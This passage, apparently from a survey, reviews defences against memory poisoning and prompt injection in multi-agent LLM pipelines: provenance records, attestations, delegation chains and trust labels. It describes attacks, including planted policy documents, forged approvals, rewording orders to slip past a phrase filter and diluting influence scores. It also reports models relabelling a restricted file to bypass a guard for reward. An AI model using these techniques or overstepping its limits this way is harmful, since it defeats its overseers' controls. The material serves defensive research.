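If every link in a chain has a weight above *τ*, the untrusted level passes along the chain to the last entry, however many times agents have summarised the text. Agents can still read and use untrusted entries, but a separate check refuses sensitive actions, such as sending money, that rely on one. The software also keeps an append-only log that records each deletion as a new event, so nobody can quietly remove an entry's history.

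Ouyang and Hou tested three attacks with a scripted agent. In the first, an outsider without a registered key planted entries directly. In the second, poisoned entries arrived by a legitimate route and carried the agent's signature. In the third, the agent itself turned an outside document into a memory. Checking signatures stopped only the first attack, while MemLineage stopped all three. Because the agent was scripted, the results confirm that the rules work as designed but don't show how often the attacks would fool real agents.

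The tests of MemLineage with live models were small. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the planted action in 5 of 20 runs and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, the counts fell to 0 of 20 and 0 of 10, though the 95% confidence intervals still include failure rates of up to 16% and 28%. Saving an entry took about a fifth of a millisecond, so speed is not an obstacle.

### A mark in the generated text

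Records can get lost when someone copies text out of the system. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the record in the wording itself.

A language model generates text one token at a time, choosing each from many candidates with different probabilities. In this scheme, every agent has a secret key. At each step, the software uses the key and the last few tokens to make some candidates slightly more likely and others slightly less. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can detect the bias over a long passage. An auditor who holds all the keys scores the text in windows of 64 tokens and looks for places where the best-matching key changes, which are the likely boundaries between agents.

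With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. The best method that used only the wording reached 73% to 77%, and two general-purpose models that tried to guess the speakers never got more than a third right. The marks did not significantly change the agents' accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics.

The marks were less useful for finding the agent responsible for a failure. With names in the transcript, three existing methods identified the right agent in 35% to 54% of cases. Removing the names cut this to 0% to 4%, and adding the marks raised it to 22% to 24%.

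The scheme also assumes agents are honest. Nian and colleagues leave forged marks and deliberate removal outside their scope, and they found that even ordinary editing weakens the signal. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced accuracy by about five percentage points. An operator also needs to control how the model chooses tokens, which companies that sell model access don't usually allow.

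The bigger limitation for a merge gate is that the mark identifies only the agent that last worded a passage. If the writer rephrases the researcher's claim about lead, the mark identifies the writer, and no mark identifies the Alder page. The method is therefore better suited to tracing a stray paragraph than to deciding whether to merge a branch.

### When poisoned memory looks like a faulty model

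Without provenance, an operator may repair the wrong part of the system. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied three reporting agents that share a database of company policies. An attacker uploads one document that reads like an ordinary compliance policy but leads the agents to put customer or patient numbers in reports where the rules forbid them. The agents retrieve it in later sessions and follow it as they would a real policy.

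The researchers wrote 70 such documents, and 65 met their criteria for a working attack that evaded the two main classifiers. In 59 of those 65 cases, the agent cited the document as its authority in its reasoning. A classifier trained to detect memory poisoning flagged nothing at any stage, although two general-purpose classifiers flagged 20% and 30% of the final reports.

An investigator who reads the logs therefore sees a forbidden number, few or no alarms, and a document that looks legitimate, and would naturally conclude that the model is at fault. If the company then retrains the model, the document stays in the database and the problem returns. Ahad and colleagues applied three published methods for diagnosing failures to 64 cases that the planted documents had caused. One method attributed the failure to the model in every case, another did so in half the cases, and the third gave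 an ambiguous result every time.

The paper also gives a proof that no audit of the model can distinguish this attack from a misaligned model, but the proof assumes that the auditor never changes the memory. Running the same model without the planted document reduced the harm for 65 of the 70 documents, which is strong evidence that the model was not the cause.

The researchers' own diagnostic test removes one document at a time, reruns the agents and checks whether the violation disappears. It found the responsible document in 21 of 24 usable scenarios and raised no false alarms in 14 clean ones. These figures come from the sixth version of the experiment, the first to meet all their targets, so they may somewhat overstate the test's accuracy.

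An orchestrator makes the same mistake if it responds to a rejected branch by switching the researcher to another model and sending it back to the same page.

### Labels that last beyond a session

Ahad and colleagues also tested a preventive measure that needs only two changes to the code. When someone uploads a document from outside, the software labels it "external" in the database. When an agent later retrieves it, the software removes phrases that look like orders to include a certain field.

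The main test paired 22 documents that had worked fully as attacks with each of five small open models, making 110 combinations. In the session after the upload, the persistent labels blocked the attack in 107 of them (97%), although in nine combinations the attack had no effect anyway. Among the other 101, the persistent labels blocked 98 attacks, while FIDES, an existing defence whose labels last only one session, blocked none. FIDES had blocked 99 of the 101 in the first session, so it failed later because the label was gone.

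The 97% figure is for the label and the phrase filter together, and the filter is the weaker part. In a separate set of 55 runs, the label survived every time. The measure blocked all 24 attacks on financial reports. On health records, it blocked 13 of 15 attacks with two of the models, but only 1 of 16 with two others. According to Ahad and colleagues, those last two models had already learned to include patient numbers from earlier reports, so removing the instruction from the document came too late.

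An attacker can also reword the order to avoid the filter, which looks for words such as "must" or "include" followed by a word such as "field". For example, "Reports carry the customer number" would pass. A stricter gate could withhold the whole document from the agents until someone approved it, so that the wording would not matter.

The label can also disappear when an agent summarises an external document and saves the summary, because the software labels the summary as internal. MemLineage's parent links address this problem, but carrying a label into a summary requires deciding which inputs the summary came from.

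### When every output comes from every input

A language model processes everything in its context together, so software outside the model can record which pages an agent read, but not which page affected which paragraph of its output. Suppose the researcher reads ten web pages, one of them planted, and writes ten paragraphs of notes. A strict record marks every paragraph as derived from all ten pages. The writer's draft inherits all ten links, as does any later work based on it. Eventually almost everything in the workspace is marked as derived from some untrusted page, and the record no longer helps the gate decide what to check.

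Ouyang and Hou tried two approaches on 13 scripted tasks, such as paying a bill, that mixed trusted and untrusted material. The first refused any sensitive action when untrusted material was in the context, and it blocked all 13 tasks. The second set a rule for each part of an action. For example, the recipient of a payment could come from a trusted bill but not from an outside note. If the agent proposed the note's recipient, the software replaced it with the one on the bill. This approach kept out every attacker's value and completed 9 of the 13 tasks.

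Such a rule checks the value itself against an authoritative source for it, so nobody has to work out what influenced the model. It would work for the lead figure if the register had an entry for the Alder. It wouldn't help with a paragraph that makes the Alder sound better than its rivals, because that paragraph has no single value to look up.

For that kind of text, a system could estimate which inputs mattered. If the estimate showed that only one paragraph relied on the Alder page, the gate could hold back that paragraph and merge the other nine. MemLineage can weight each parent by having a second model read the new entry and score that parent's influence. It can also use the model's *attention*, the internal weights the model gives to different parts of its context, but only when the operator has access to the model's internals. The simplest option gives every parent a weight of 1,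 which produces the strict record again.

An estimate can miss the input that mattered. Ouyang and Hou show how this happens when agents summarise a text repeatedly. They assume that the second model gives the first link a score of 0.9 and each later link 70% of the previous score, so the five links in a chain score 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. The untrusted label disappears at the fifth summary with a threshold of 0.3, and at the third with a threshold of 0.5. An operator who tested only the first link might consider either threshold safe.

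The scores in that example come from a script, so they show what happens when an estimate fades but don't measure how quickly a real model's estimates fade. Any miss is serious, though, because MemLineage by default treats a new entry as fully trusted when no parent scores above the threshold.

An attacker can also cause a miss deliberately. Surrounding the planted text with a lot of trusted material could lower its score, and in the scripted test an attack got through because it scored 0.2 and the threshold was 0.3. The attacker might also include claims in the planted text that it had no influence, to mislead the scoring model. MemLineage presents candidate texts to that model as quoted data and cuts each one to 2,000 bytes. The cut limits how much an attacker can write but could also hide an influential passage further down a long page. The model also can't score a parent that the software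 never recorded.

Two stricter settings stopped the scripted versions of these attacks. One makes the software refuse sensitive actions based on entries without parents, and the other makes it count every parent with a score above zero. The first blocked one of four harmless tasks, in which the user had saved a direct instruction to send an email. The second blocked none of the four, but a real scoring model may rarely give exactly zero, in which case the record would be nearly as broad as the strict one.

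A strict record causes unnecessary checks, which the operator will notice, whereas a wrong estimate removes a warning, possibly without anyone noticing until the damage appears. It is therefore safer for the gate to rely on what the agent read, and to use estimates only to decide which parts a reviewer should examine first. The record can keep reads and estimates separate. Wang and colleagues, for instance, mark a link as a "candidate" when content may have flowed from an input to a claim but nothing establishes that the input supports the claim.

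An operator can also make the strict record more precise by giving each agent less to read. If ten sub-agents each read one page on their own branch, each set of notes comes from one page, and the gate can reject the Alder notes without touching the rest. This uses more tokens, and none of the sub-agents can compare pages. The writer still reads all the notes that pass, so its draft comes from every remaining page, but by then the gate has checked each page's notes separately.

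## Signed statements about agents and their work

A provenance record helps a merge gate only if the gate can check who wrote it and whether anyone has changed it since. An *attestation* is a statement, signed by an identified party, that some fact about an agent or its work is true. The signature makes both checks possible.

### Hashes, signatures and single-use tokens

An attestation identifies a piece of work by its hash, so nobody can reuse the attestation for a different version, and its signature shows who made the statement. In a public-key scheme, the signer computes the signature from the statement using a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the statement. Producing a valid signature without the private key is not feasible. HMAC takes less computation but uses one secret key for both signing and checking, so any program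 that can check a signature can also forge one.

An attacker can also copy a genuine statement and present it again. If the orchestrator signs an order to merge, a poisoned sub-agent could save it and resend it a week later. A *single-use token* prevents this by including a *nonce*, a random number that the gate accepts only once. The token usually includes an expiry time as well.

### A sample attestation for one branch

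A signature placed directly on a file could mean that the signer wrote the file or that the signer considers it fit for use, and the signer and whoever checks the signature have to agree on which. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software on its way from authors to users. Its *Software attestations* page removes this ambiguity with a structure in which a *subject* identifies the work, a *predicate* contains a claim about it, and an outer *envelope* carries the signature. SLSA recommends writing the statement in the format of in-toto, an open-source framework for such claims. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* matches subjects purely by hash, so renaming a file doesn't affect the match.

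Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, extend the format to link a commit to the agent sessions that produced it. Adapted to the researcher's branch, their fields might look like this:

| Part | Field | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Work described | Hash of the branch's final commit |
| Predicate | Created by | The software running the researcher |
| Predicate | Starting commit | Hash of the shared state when the branch opened |
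| Predicate | Session log | Hash of the full log of prompts and tool calls |
| Predicate | Parent session | The orchestrator's session |
| Predicate | Model and tools | The model actually used, a browser, a file editor |
| Predicate | Context | Hashes of the saved Alder page and magazine review |
| Predicate | Owner | The purchasing manager |
| Predicate | Result | Completed |
| Envelope | Signature | Covers every field above |

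Kainan and Hershman point out that a valid signature doesn't show that the signer included every relevant fact. It also doesn't stop somebody from deleting the statement, so a gate has to reject any branch that arrives without a signed statement. They present a design but don't report using it.

The value of a signed statement depends on who holds the key. SLSA's *Build* track ranks systems that turn source code into packages by how well they protect the record of each build. At level 1, a record exists but is easy to forge. At level 2, the build platform signs the record. At level 3, the platform also keeps the key away from the steps it runs and prevents one run from influencing another. A sub-agent resembles one of those steps, so the software that runs it should hold the key somewhere the sub-agent can't read. Li and colleagues' tests showed that an environment variable doesn't meet this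 requirement.

The altered Cline release illustrates both requirements of level 3. The attacker published it with a stolen token, so a registry that required a signed statement from Cline's official release job would have rejected it. SLSA makes the same argument about an attack on Codecov, in which the attacker uploaded a malicious file with leaked credentials. But if the attacker had used the shared cache to make Cline's own release job build the altered package, the platform would have signed a true statement that the official job produced it. The requirement to keep runs from influencing one another is meant to prevent this.

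### Four claims an attestation can carry

A gate has to check which type of claim a signature supports, because each type of claim leaves a different way for the false lead figure to get through.

| Claim | Suitable signer | How the false figure can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| This agent made this | The software running the agent | The researcher did write it |
| This software ran | A monitor or processor that measured the software | The approved model read the planted page |
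| This test passed on this exact version | The verifier | The test only compared the draft with the notes |
| This party authorised it | An approval service that agents can't use | The manager approved it without checking |

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a system in which the software around an agent hashes each output as it leaves and signs the hash, to support the claim that the agent made it. The agent never holds the signing key and can't fill in any of the signed fields.

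Supporting a claim that certain software ran requires measuring that software. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a monitor that compares an agent's model, tools and standing instructions with approved versions, and blocks the agent from starting if anything differs. The monitor doesn't repeat the check on agents that the request reaches later, so an orchestrator using this method would need to run the check for every sub-agent. The monitor doesn't sign its results, because the same program takes the measurements and acts on them.

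A signature becomes useful when the measurement happens on someone else's machine. For this case, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) runs a publicly known safety filter inside a protected area of a processor. The hardware signs a measurement of the filter's code together with a hash of the user's input and the agent's response. The user can confirm that this filter handled this response, while the agent's code stays private.

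The in-toto framework has a predicate for test results that lists the outcome, the configuration and the tests that passed. The gate can also sign its own decision in SLSA's *verification summary* format, which records who decided, which policy they applied, which attestations they considered and whether the work passed. If the Alder figure got through, an investigator could use the summary to find the rule that admitted it.

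At its highest level, SLSA's *Source* track requires human reviewers to approve the final version, so a later change needs another review. Each approval also applies to only one context, such as a particular branch of a particular repository, so approving the researcher's notes for the filter report would not approve them for the team's memory.

*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) applies similar limits to authorisation. It studies agents that draft the rules for sharing data between companies, including rules that bind the agents themselves. A human must approve each draft before a service that no agent can contact issues a short-lived, single-use token tied to the draft's hash. The token proves which account approved which text, but not that a human did so, because agents sometimes submit approvals through human accounts.

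Even a genuine human approval may rest on a misunderstanding. Lee and Lee made 90 single edits to a data-sharing agreement, and 75 changed what it permitted or required. Six of these changed only a field's sensitivity label, for instance by marking the recipient of a shipment as public information. All six loosened the protection, but an automatic check for changes to the policy's text passed them all. A reviewer who relied on that check would have approved an agreement quite different from what the text appeared to mean.

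### Delegation chains

When sub-agents start their own sub-agents, whoever receives a request needs to know whether the agent making it belongs to the team and how many levels below the main agent it is. Lee and Lee propose a chain of signatures for this. Suppose the certifier in the filter example shares its test reports under an agreement that lets the company's main agent delegate access to a sub-agent, but doesn't let that sub-agent delegate it further.

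1. The company's *connector*, the trusted software that links it to the data exchange, issues a key to the orchestrator.
2. The orchestrator starts the researcher, which has its own key pair, and signs the researcher's public key.
3. The researcher sends the certifier its public key, the agreement's identifier, the time and the chain of signatures.
4. The certifier follows the chain back to the key that the connector issued and counts the signatures. There is one, so the researcher is one step below the orchestrator.
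5. The certifier looks up what the agreement currently allows an agent at that depth to read.

If the researcher starts a helper and signs its key, the certifier counts two steps and refuses the request. The helper can't appear to be one step below the orchestrator because the orchestrator never signed its key. The chain itself carries no permissions, so a stolen copy is useless once the agreement ends, as long as the certifier checks that the agreement is still in force.

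Lee and Lee have not evaluated this part of their design, and they acknowledge its drawbacks. The certifier has to be available for every action, and it can't cut off one sub-agent without amending the whole agreement. The researcher can also read a report legitimately and paste it into the helper's instructions, and the chain doesn't prevent this. And because the chain links keys, not agents, the certifier couldn't tell the researcher and the helper apart if the researcher shared its private key with the helper.

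Liu and Yu examined what an attacker can do with a sub-agent's stolen key. They compared three kinds of chain for agents run by different operators. In two of them, a new record names its parent but carries only the child's signature, so the attacker can claim any parent and could blame an innocent operator for a bad output. The third kind also requires the parent's signature on the link, and they prove that the attacker can't forge this without breaking the signature scheme or the hash.

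The extra signature adds little time. In a test with a local language model, a task took 813 milliseconds on average with it and 771 with no attestation. The bigger drawback is that the delegation fails if the parent isn't online to sign.

None of the three chains helps when both agents run under the same operator's key, as when a company signs for all its sub-agents with one key. A thief who has that key can choose any point and rewrite everything the operator signed after it.

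### An experiment with a stolen signing key

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested whether authorisation checks still protect a system after its reviewer has failed. In their four-agent pipeline, a Supervisor passed each task to a Researcher, which gathered information, then to a Validator, which reviewed the task, and finally to an Executor, which could alter a database of 1,000 email records. Only the Researcher and the Validator used a language model, from the Gemma 4 family. The team wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran each with three random seeds, giving 180 trials per condition.

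In the attack called memory poisoning, a malicious routine replaced the Validator and forged an approval for every task. In the other attack, called agent hijacking, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a fabricated approval, and the real Validator had to judge the resulting summary. The defence made the Executor check a single-use HMAC token tied to the task and a separate policy on allowed actions before acting. The Executor consulted the policy without relying on the Validator.

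| Attack | Executor's checks | Unsafe tasks carried out | Unsafe tasks where the attack defeated the review | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | Off | 0% | 0% | 59% |
| Agent hijacking | On | 0% | 0% | 49% |

Memory poisoning led to every unsafe task being carried out when the checks were off, but to none when they were on, even though the Validator was still fully compromised.

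Safin and colleagues then gave the attacker the signing key and tested the two checks separately. With the token alone, every unsafe task went ahead, just as it had with no checks. The policy alone blocked them all. As they put it, "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". They ran this comparison with only one seed and 60 trials per condition.

More seeds would hardly have changed the memory-poisoning results, because most of them follow from the design. The routine that replaced the Validator always approved, so the review was certain to fail. An attacker with the key can always make a valid token. In the main tests, the policy used the same "safe" and "unsafe" labels as the scoring, so it could not have missed an unsafe task. The experiment confirms that the software enforces the policy it receives, but does not test whether an operator could write a good one.

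A further test partly addresses this. Without using the labels, Safin and colleagues wrote a short list of permitted actions and the data each could access. The list matched the labels on all 60 tasks and again blocked every unsafe task. But the same group wrote both the list and the tasks, and there were only 13 types of action.

In the hijacking tests, which depended on a real model's judgement, the Validator never approved an unsafe task, even with the Executor's checks off. But the fabricated approval led it to block about half of the safe tasks (59% without the Executor's checks and 49% with them). The difference is probably chance, since those checks can't make the Validator approve more tasks. An extra model call that removed claims of prior approval before the review cut the share of blocked safe tasks to 7%. The Validator then approved about 4% of unsafe tasks, or roughly three of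 72, and the policy stopped them. The policy is therefore a useful backstop when the Validator makes a mistake as well as when it is compromised.

This kind of policy limits which actions an agent can take, so it suits a rule such as "the researcher may not write to the team's memory". It would not catch the false lead figure, because the researcher may write lead figures in its notes.

### Checking where authority came from

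The agents could not change Safin and colleagues' policy. If agents can change the information a check relies on, the check may fail even if no key is stolen. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this in the first study from POLIS, a research programme on rules for groups of agents.

A planning agent at a fictional organisation, Alpha, held a restricted file and had to find a specialist to work on it, either inside Alpha or, for a higher reward, at another organisation, Beta. The file could go to Beta only with approval or, in some scenarios, after its sensitive content was removed with authorisation. The reward for staying inside Alpha ranged from 10 points down to 2, while the reward for using Beta stayed at 10. Four models ran 96 scenarios each, under six sets of rules.

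| Rules | Forbidden transfers, of 384 | Tasks completed without one, of 384 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 332 |
| Brief written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed written rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Software guard that checks the file's current label | 22 | 358 |
| Software guard that checks the original permission and any authorised change | 0 | 367 |

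The guard that relied on the file's current label failed 22 times, all in one group of 96 runs. In those runs, an ordinary step such as relabelling or reformatting the file could change its label from forbidden to allowed, although nobody had authorised the transfer. The guard that checked the original permission let nothing through in the same runs.

Abdullah X deliberately built this weakness into the test, so the finding is that models used it without being told to. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22 failures and Mistral Small 4 for the other four, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini had none. In one run, DeepSeek noted that the current policy blocked the better route, relabelled the file and sent it to Beta. The agent had not been poisoned and was pursuing its reward, so ordinary agents pose this risk too.

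The detailed written rule did as well as the better guard. Agents given the rule never attempted a forbidden transfer. In 51 runs, agents under the guard did attempt one, but the guard blocked every attempt, and 44 of those runs still finished the task properly. The guard is the safer choice for containment because text on a planted page can lead an agent to ignore a written rule, although the study included no such attack. The rule may also be less reliable than its perfect score suggests, since agents made seven forbidden transfers when the instructions combined a detailed rule with the file's original permission.

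The test was small and artificial. Only the planning agent made decisions, the models were well behind today's best, and zero failures in 384 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%. The principle still applies directly to a merge gate. If the researcher's notes include a line saying they came from the open web, and the gate reads that line from the branch, the researcher can lose it by rewriting the notes. The gate should look up the source in the signed record instead.

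### How far the record can be trusted

Premise 2 of the containment argument requires the record of who made a branch, and from what, to be true. A valid signature shows that somebody with the key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. It guarantees that the record is true only if the signing software recorded every input, the key is still secret, and the gate's list of accepted keys contains only genuine ones. The software, the key store and the list are therefore all part of the trusted base.

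SLSA advises trusting a small number of platforms and automatically checking whatever they produce. An operator can follow this advice by having one well-protected program sign for every branch with a single key. One key is easier to guard than thirty, but anyone who stole it could forge the history of the whole workspace.

Premise 2 can hold quite well when keys are sound and logging is complete, but it concerns only the history of the work. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that provenance can establish where an agent came from and how it was built, but not whether its behaviour matches what its principal wanted. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) likewise warns against automatically treating signed build records as proof that software is safe or meets its requirements. A researcher with an approved model, a genuine key and a complete record can still obey the Alder page and send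 the gate a false lead figure with valid records.

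## Trust labels and clearance checks

A merge gate can limit where the lead figure goes by comparing the trust label on the researcher's notes with what each destination requires, even when nobody knows the figure is false. Trust labels and clearance checks date from the 1970s, when security researchers were working out how one computer could safely hold data at several security levels.

### Secrecy and integrity

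The Bell-LaPadula model protects secrets by assigning ranked levels to people, programs and files and letting information move only upwards. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* gives its rules as "No read up, no write down." A clerk cleared for confidential files may not open a top-secret one, and a general may not copy a top-secret file into a confidential one.

Biba's model reverses both rules to protect *integrity*, which means that nobody changes data incorrectly. A program may not write to anything above its own level, because its work may be unreliable, or read anything below its level, because that could mislead it. Biba also described a softer version, the *low-water mark* policy, which lets a program read anything but lowers the program's level to match any lower-level data it reads. Most of the label schemes for agents follow this version.

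Containing a poisoned sub-agent is mainly an integrity problem. The Alder page is public, so a secrecy rule lets anyone read it, and Bell-LaPadula would let its contents flow up into the company's most secret files. Biba's integrity rules keep a claim from the open web out of the list of approved suppliers. Secrecy matters when planted text gets an agent to send out something confidential, such as the prices Alder's competitors have quoted.

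A single scale can't represent both secrecy and integrity. If one level stood for both, Bell-LaPadula would let information move only up and Biba would let it move only down, so nothing could move between levels. Ray (2018), in course slides at Colorado State University, therefore recommends two independent labels.

Trust labels guard against bad sources but not against hallucination, which limits every scheme of this kind. Integrity differs from secrecy here because a program can't leak a secret it has never read but can introduce bad data without reading any, as Purdue University's lecture slides *Integrity* point out. If the researcher reads only the certifier's register and then gets a figure wrong, its notes still carry the highest trust label.

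### Arithmetic with labels

APPA, the system in which disposable child branches read untrusted content, uses a label with two parts, (*R*, *t*). *R* is the set of people and organisations that may read the data, and *t* is a trust level on a fixed scale. Suppose the scale runs from 0 for the open web, through 1 for material a colleague has checked, to 2 for the company's own records and the certifier's register. (A higher number means more trust here, the reverse of MemLineage's scale.) When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result has the label

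(*R*₁, *t*₁) ∧ (*R*₂, *t*₂) = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, min(*t*₁, *t*₂))

When two pieces of data are combined, only people allowed to read both may read the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as the less trustworthy of the two. The agent's own label combines the labels of everything in its context, because a language model processes all of it together.

A clearance check then tests whether *t* is at least as high as the destination requires and whether *R* includes everyone who can read the destination.

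Suppose one agent does the whole filter job, and the only possible readers are the manager, the buyer, the engineer and the certifier. The manager and the buyer can read the team's memory, which requires a trust level of 2.

| Step | Label of what the agent reads | Agent's label afterwards | May write to memory | May email the certifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | (all four, 2) | Yes | Yes |
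| Reads confidential quotes | (manager and buyer, 2) | (manager and buyer, 2) | Yes | No |
| Reads the Alder page | (all four, 0) | (manager and buyer, 0) | No | No |
| Reads the certifier's register | (all four, 2) | (manager and buyer, 0) | No | No |

Reading the register doesn't help, even though it is fully trustworthy, because another read can't enlarge an intersection or raise a minimum. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once a check of this kind has failed, no further reads can make it pass. With four readers and three trust levels, a label can fall at most six times. Engineers call this fall *taint*. The agent can go on reading and reasoning, but it can no longer record its conclusion in memory or discuss it with the certifier.

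Enforcing taint labels can keep an agent from completing many ordinary tasks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) added similar labels to a simple agent running GPT-4o and tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. With no attack under way, enforcing the labels cut the share of completed Slack tasks from 93% to 20% and of banking tasks from 99% to 38%. The share of completed travel tasks didn't fall, because the policy let the agent use many of the travel tools even after it had read untrusted text.

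A merge can spread the same problem through a shared workspace. If the researcher's notes, which have trust level 0, go into a file that thirty agents read, all thirty fall to level 0. An operator can keep low-trust material in separate files, but some agent eventually has to use it.

### Planning without reading

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023 for agents that use untrusted text. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never sees the untrusted text. A *quarantined* model reads that text but has no tools. An instruction planted in the text can mislead the quarantined model, but it never reaches the privileged one.

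This protects the choice of actions but not the data those actions use. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. The privileged model plans three steps: read the messages, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the time. If someone has posted their own address in the channel as Bob's, the agent sends the time to that person, even though it has followed the plan exactly.

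CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, adds labels to close this gap. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tags and allows or blocks the call. For example, a policy could block sending anything to an address that came from a channel where anyone can post. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks.

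A CaMeL policy checks one tool call at a time, so it is poorly suited to rules about a whole job. For example, an operator might want every plan that records a supplier in memory to look up the certifier's register first. Nikolaou and colleagues add a stage that tests a plan against such rules before any tool runs. Their software converts the plan into a map of its possible states, and a program called a model checker searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. One of their rules forbids the agent from disconnecting a computer whose name came from the quarantined model until it has run a confirmation step. When the checker finds a violation, the privileged model receives a description of it and tries to repair the plan. This avoids running a plan that would have failed near the end, but the checker may reject some safe plans because the map allows every loop to run any number of times.

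Fixing the plan in advance also works badly when the right steps depend on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a calendar event if any of the latest three emails asks for a meeting. Their system, FIDES, stores untrusted values in named variables, which the planning model can pass to tools without seeing their contents. If the next step depends on a variable's contents, a quarantined model reads them and returns an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a policy can let the agent act on it but not on free text from the same email.

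FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when its policies were on, while 21 attacks succeeded with them off, compared with 152 against the simple agent. The full system completed between 41% and 59% of tasks, depending on the type. On every type except travel, it did better than the simple agent with enforced labels. Some of the lost performance came from GPT-4o handling the variables badly, since switching to o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. The tested version did not use fixed answer types, so these results don't show how well one-bit answers work.

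### A child branch that absorbs the taint

In APPA, an ordinary agent branches its own conversation when it has to read something untrusted, much as a sub-agent branches the files. APPA therefore doesn't need a permanent pair of models.

Each tool in APPA has a *contract* that states the label its results will carry and the label an agent needs to call it. Before a call, software outside the model computes the label the agent would have afterwards and compares it with the contract's requirements. When the tool returns, the software checks the actual result against the contract before the agent sees it.

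Before allowing a call, APPA checks the label the agent would have afterwards, which matters for tools that both read and send. One tool in the tests reads a confidential legal packet and emails it to an outside lawyer in a single step. Before the call, the agent has read nothing confidential, so its current label would allow an email to anyone. APPA refuses the call because the label the agent would have afterwards excludes the lawyer.

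A child branch has a beginning, a middle and three possible endings.

1. The child receives a copy of the parent's conversation and starts with the parent's label.
2. Everything the child reads lowers the child's label and leaves the parent's alone.
3. The child ends in one of these ways:
   - The system discards it, and the parent learns nothing.
   - It returns a value with a label. If this would lower the parent's label, the parent has to accept the drop first.
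   - It returns a value in a form that the parent fixed before the child read anything. (A registered program that cleans the value, for instance by removing personal details, can take the place of the form.)

The child has to start with the parent's label because it has a copy of everything the parent has read. If the parent had seen the confidential quotes, a child with a fresh label could email them to anybody.

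Let *L*ₚ be the parent's label when the branch opens, and let *D*₁, …, *D*ₙ be the labels of what the child reads. The branch-confinement theorem states that the child's label becomes *L*ₚ ∧ *D*₁ ∧ … ∧ *D*ₙ, and that none of the child's actions changes the parent's label. If the system discards the child, the parent keeps the label *L*ₚ. If the child returns a value *v*, the parent's label becomes *L*ₚ ∧ label(*v*). Special approvals, such as a manager's permission for one refund, never pass between parent and child.

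The proof is short because the software limits when labels change and where approvals apply. An agent's label changes only when a value enters that agent's context, and what a child reads enters only the child's context. An approval names one conversation and one exact call, so it is not valid for any other. The theorem therefore holds only if the software keeps the two contexts separate and the contracts are accurate. It covers only labels and approvals, so discarding a child does not undo an email it has already sent.

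In the filter example, the agent could have opened a child to read the Alder page. Discarding the child would leave the parent at trust level 2 and still able to write to memory, but the parent would have learned nothing about the Alder. If the child returned its notes as free text, they would carry trust level 0 and lower the parent's level as much as reading the page would have. Only the fixed form might let the parent learn something about the Alder and keep its trust label.

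### What fits through a fixed form

Kravchenko and colleagues illustrate the form with a support agent that reads a public issue tracker and updates an internal database. If the agent read an issue directly, it could no longer write to the database. So it opens a child with a form that has fields for the ticket number, severity and affected component. The child reads the issue and fills in the form. The software checks that every field holds a permitted value, passes the values to the parent and discards the rest of the child's conversation. Forms can contain whole numbers within set limits and choices from fixed lists, but no free text.

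If the form allows 10,000 ticket numbers, 4 severities and 8 components, there are 10,000 × 4 × 8 = 320,000 ways to fill it in. An attacker who controls the page, and through it the child, can pass at most log₂ 320,000, or about 18.3, bits to the parent, apart from signals such as how long the child takes. A free-text field of 500 characters, at 8 bits each, could carry 4,000 bits.

Most of the 18.3 bits come from the ticket number. If the parent already has the number of the ticket it sent the child to read, it can drop that field, leaving 32 possible forms, or 5 bits. But the limit applies to each return, so an attacker who files a hundred tickets can pass 500 bits.

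A small form makes it very hard to pass along a hidden instruction, but it does little to prevent a lie. The attacker needs only one of the 32 possible ways to fill in the form, such as rating a serious security hole as low severity and assigning it to the wrong team. For the water filters, a form with a percentage from 0 to 100 and a yes-or-no field for certification has 202 possible values, or less than 8 bits, but an attacker can still enter "99, yes" when that is false.

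In APPA, a value that fits the form stays untrusted, and lowers the parent's label, unless the operator has decided in advance that values in this form count as trusted. The theorem ensures that the software computes the parent's label correctly from that decision, but the decision itself may be wrong. Trusting values in this way is reasonable for a severity rating that a person will look at again, but it would be reckless for a lead figure that decides a purchase.

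Operators can reduce the risk by letting the agent choose only from values whose consequences they can accept. In one of the tests, an agent sorting email could mark messages as "normal" or "spam" but not as "important", so an attacker could not use a message to get it marked as important. An attacker could still get a genuine message marked as spam.

### Results with and without branches

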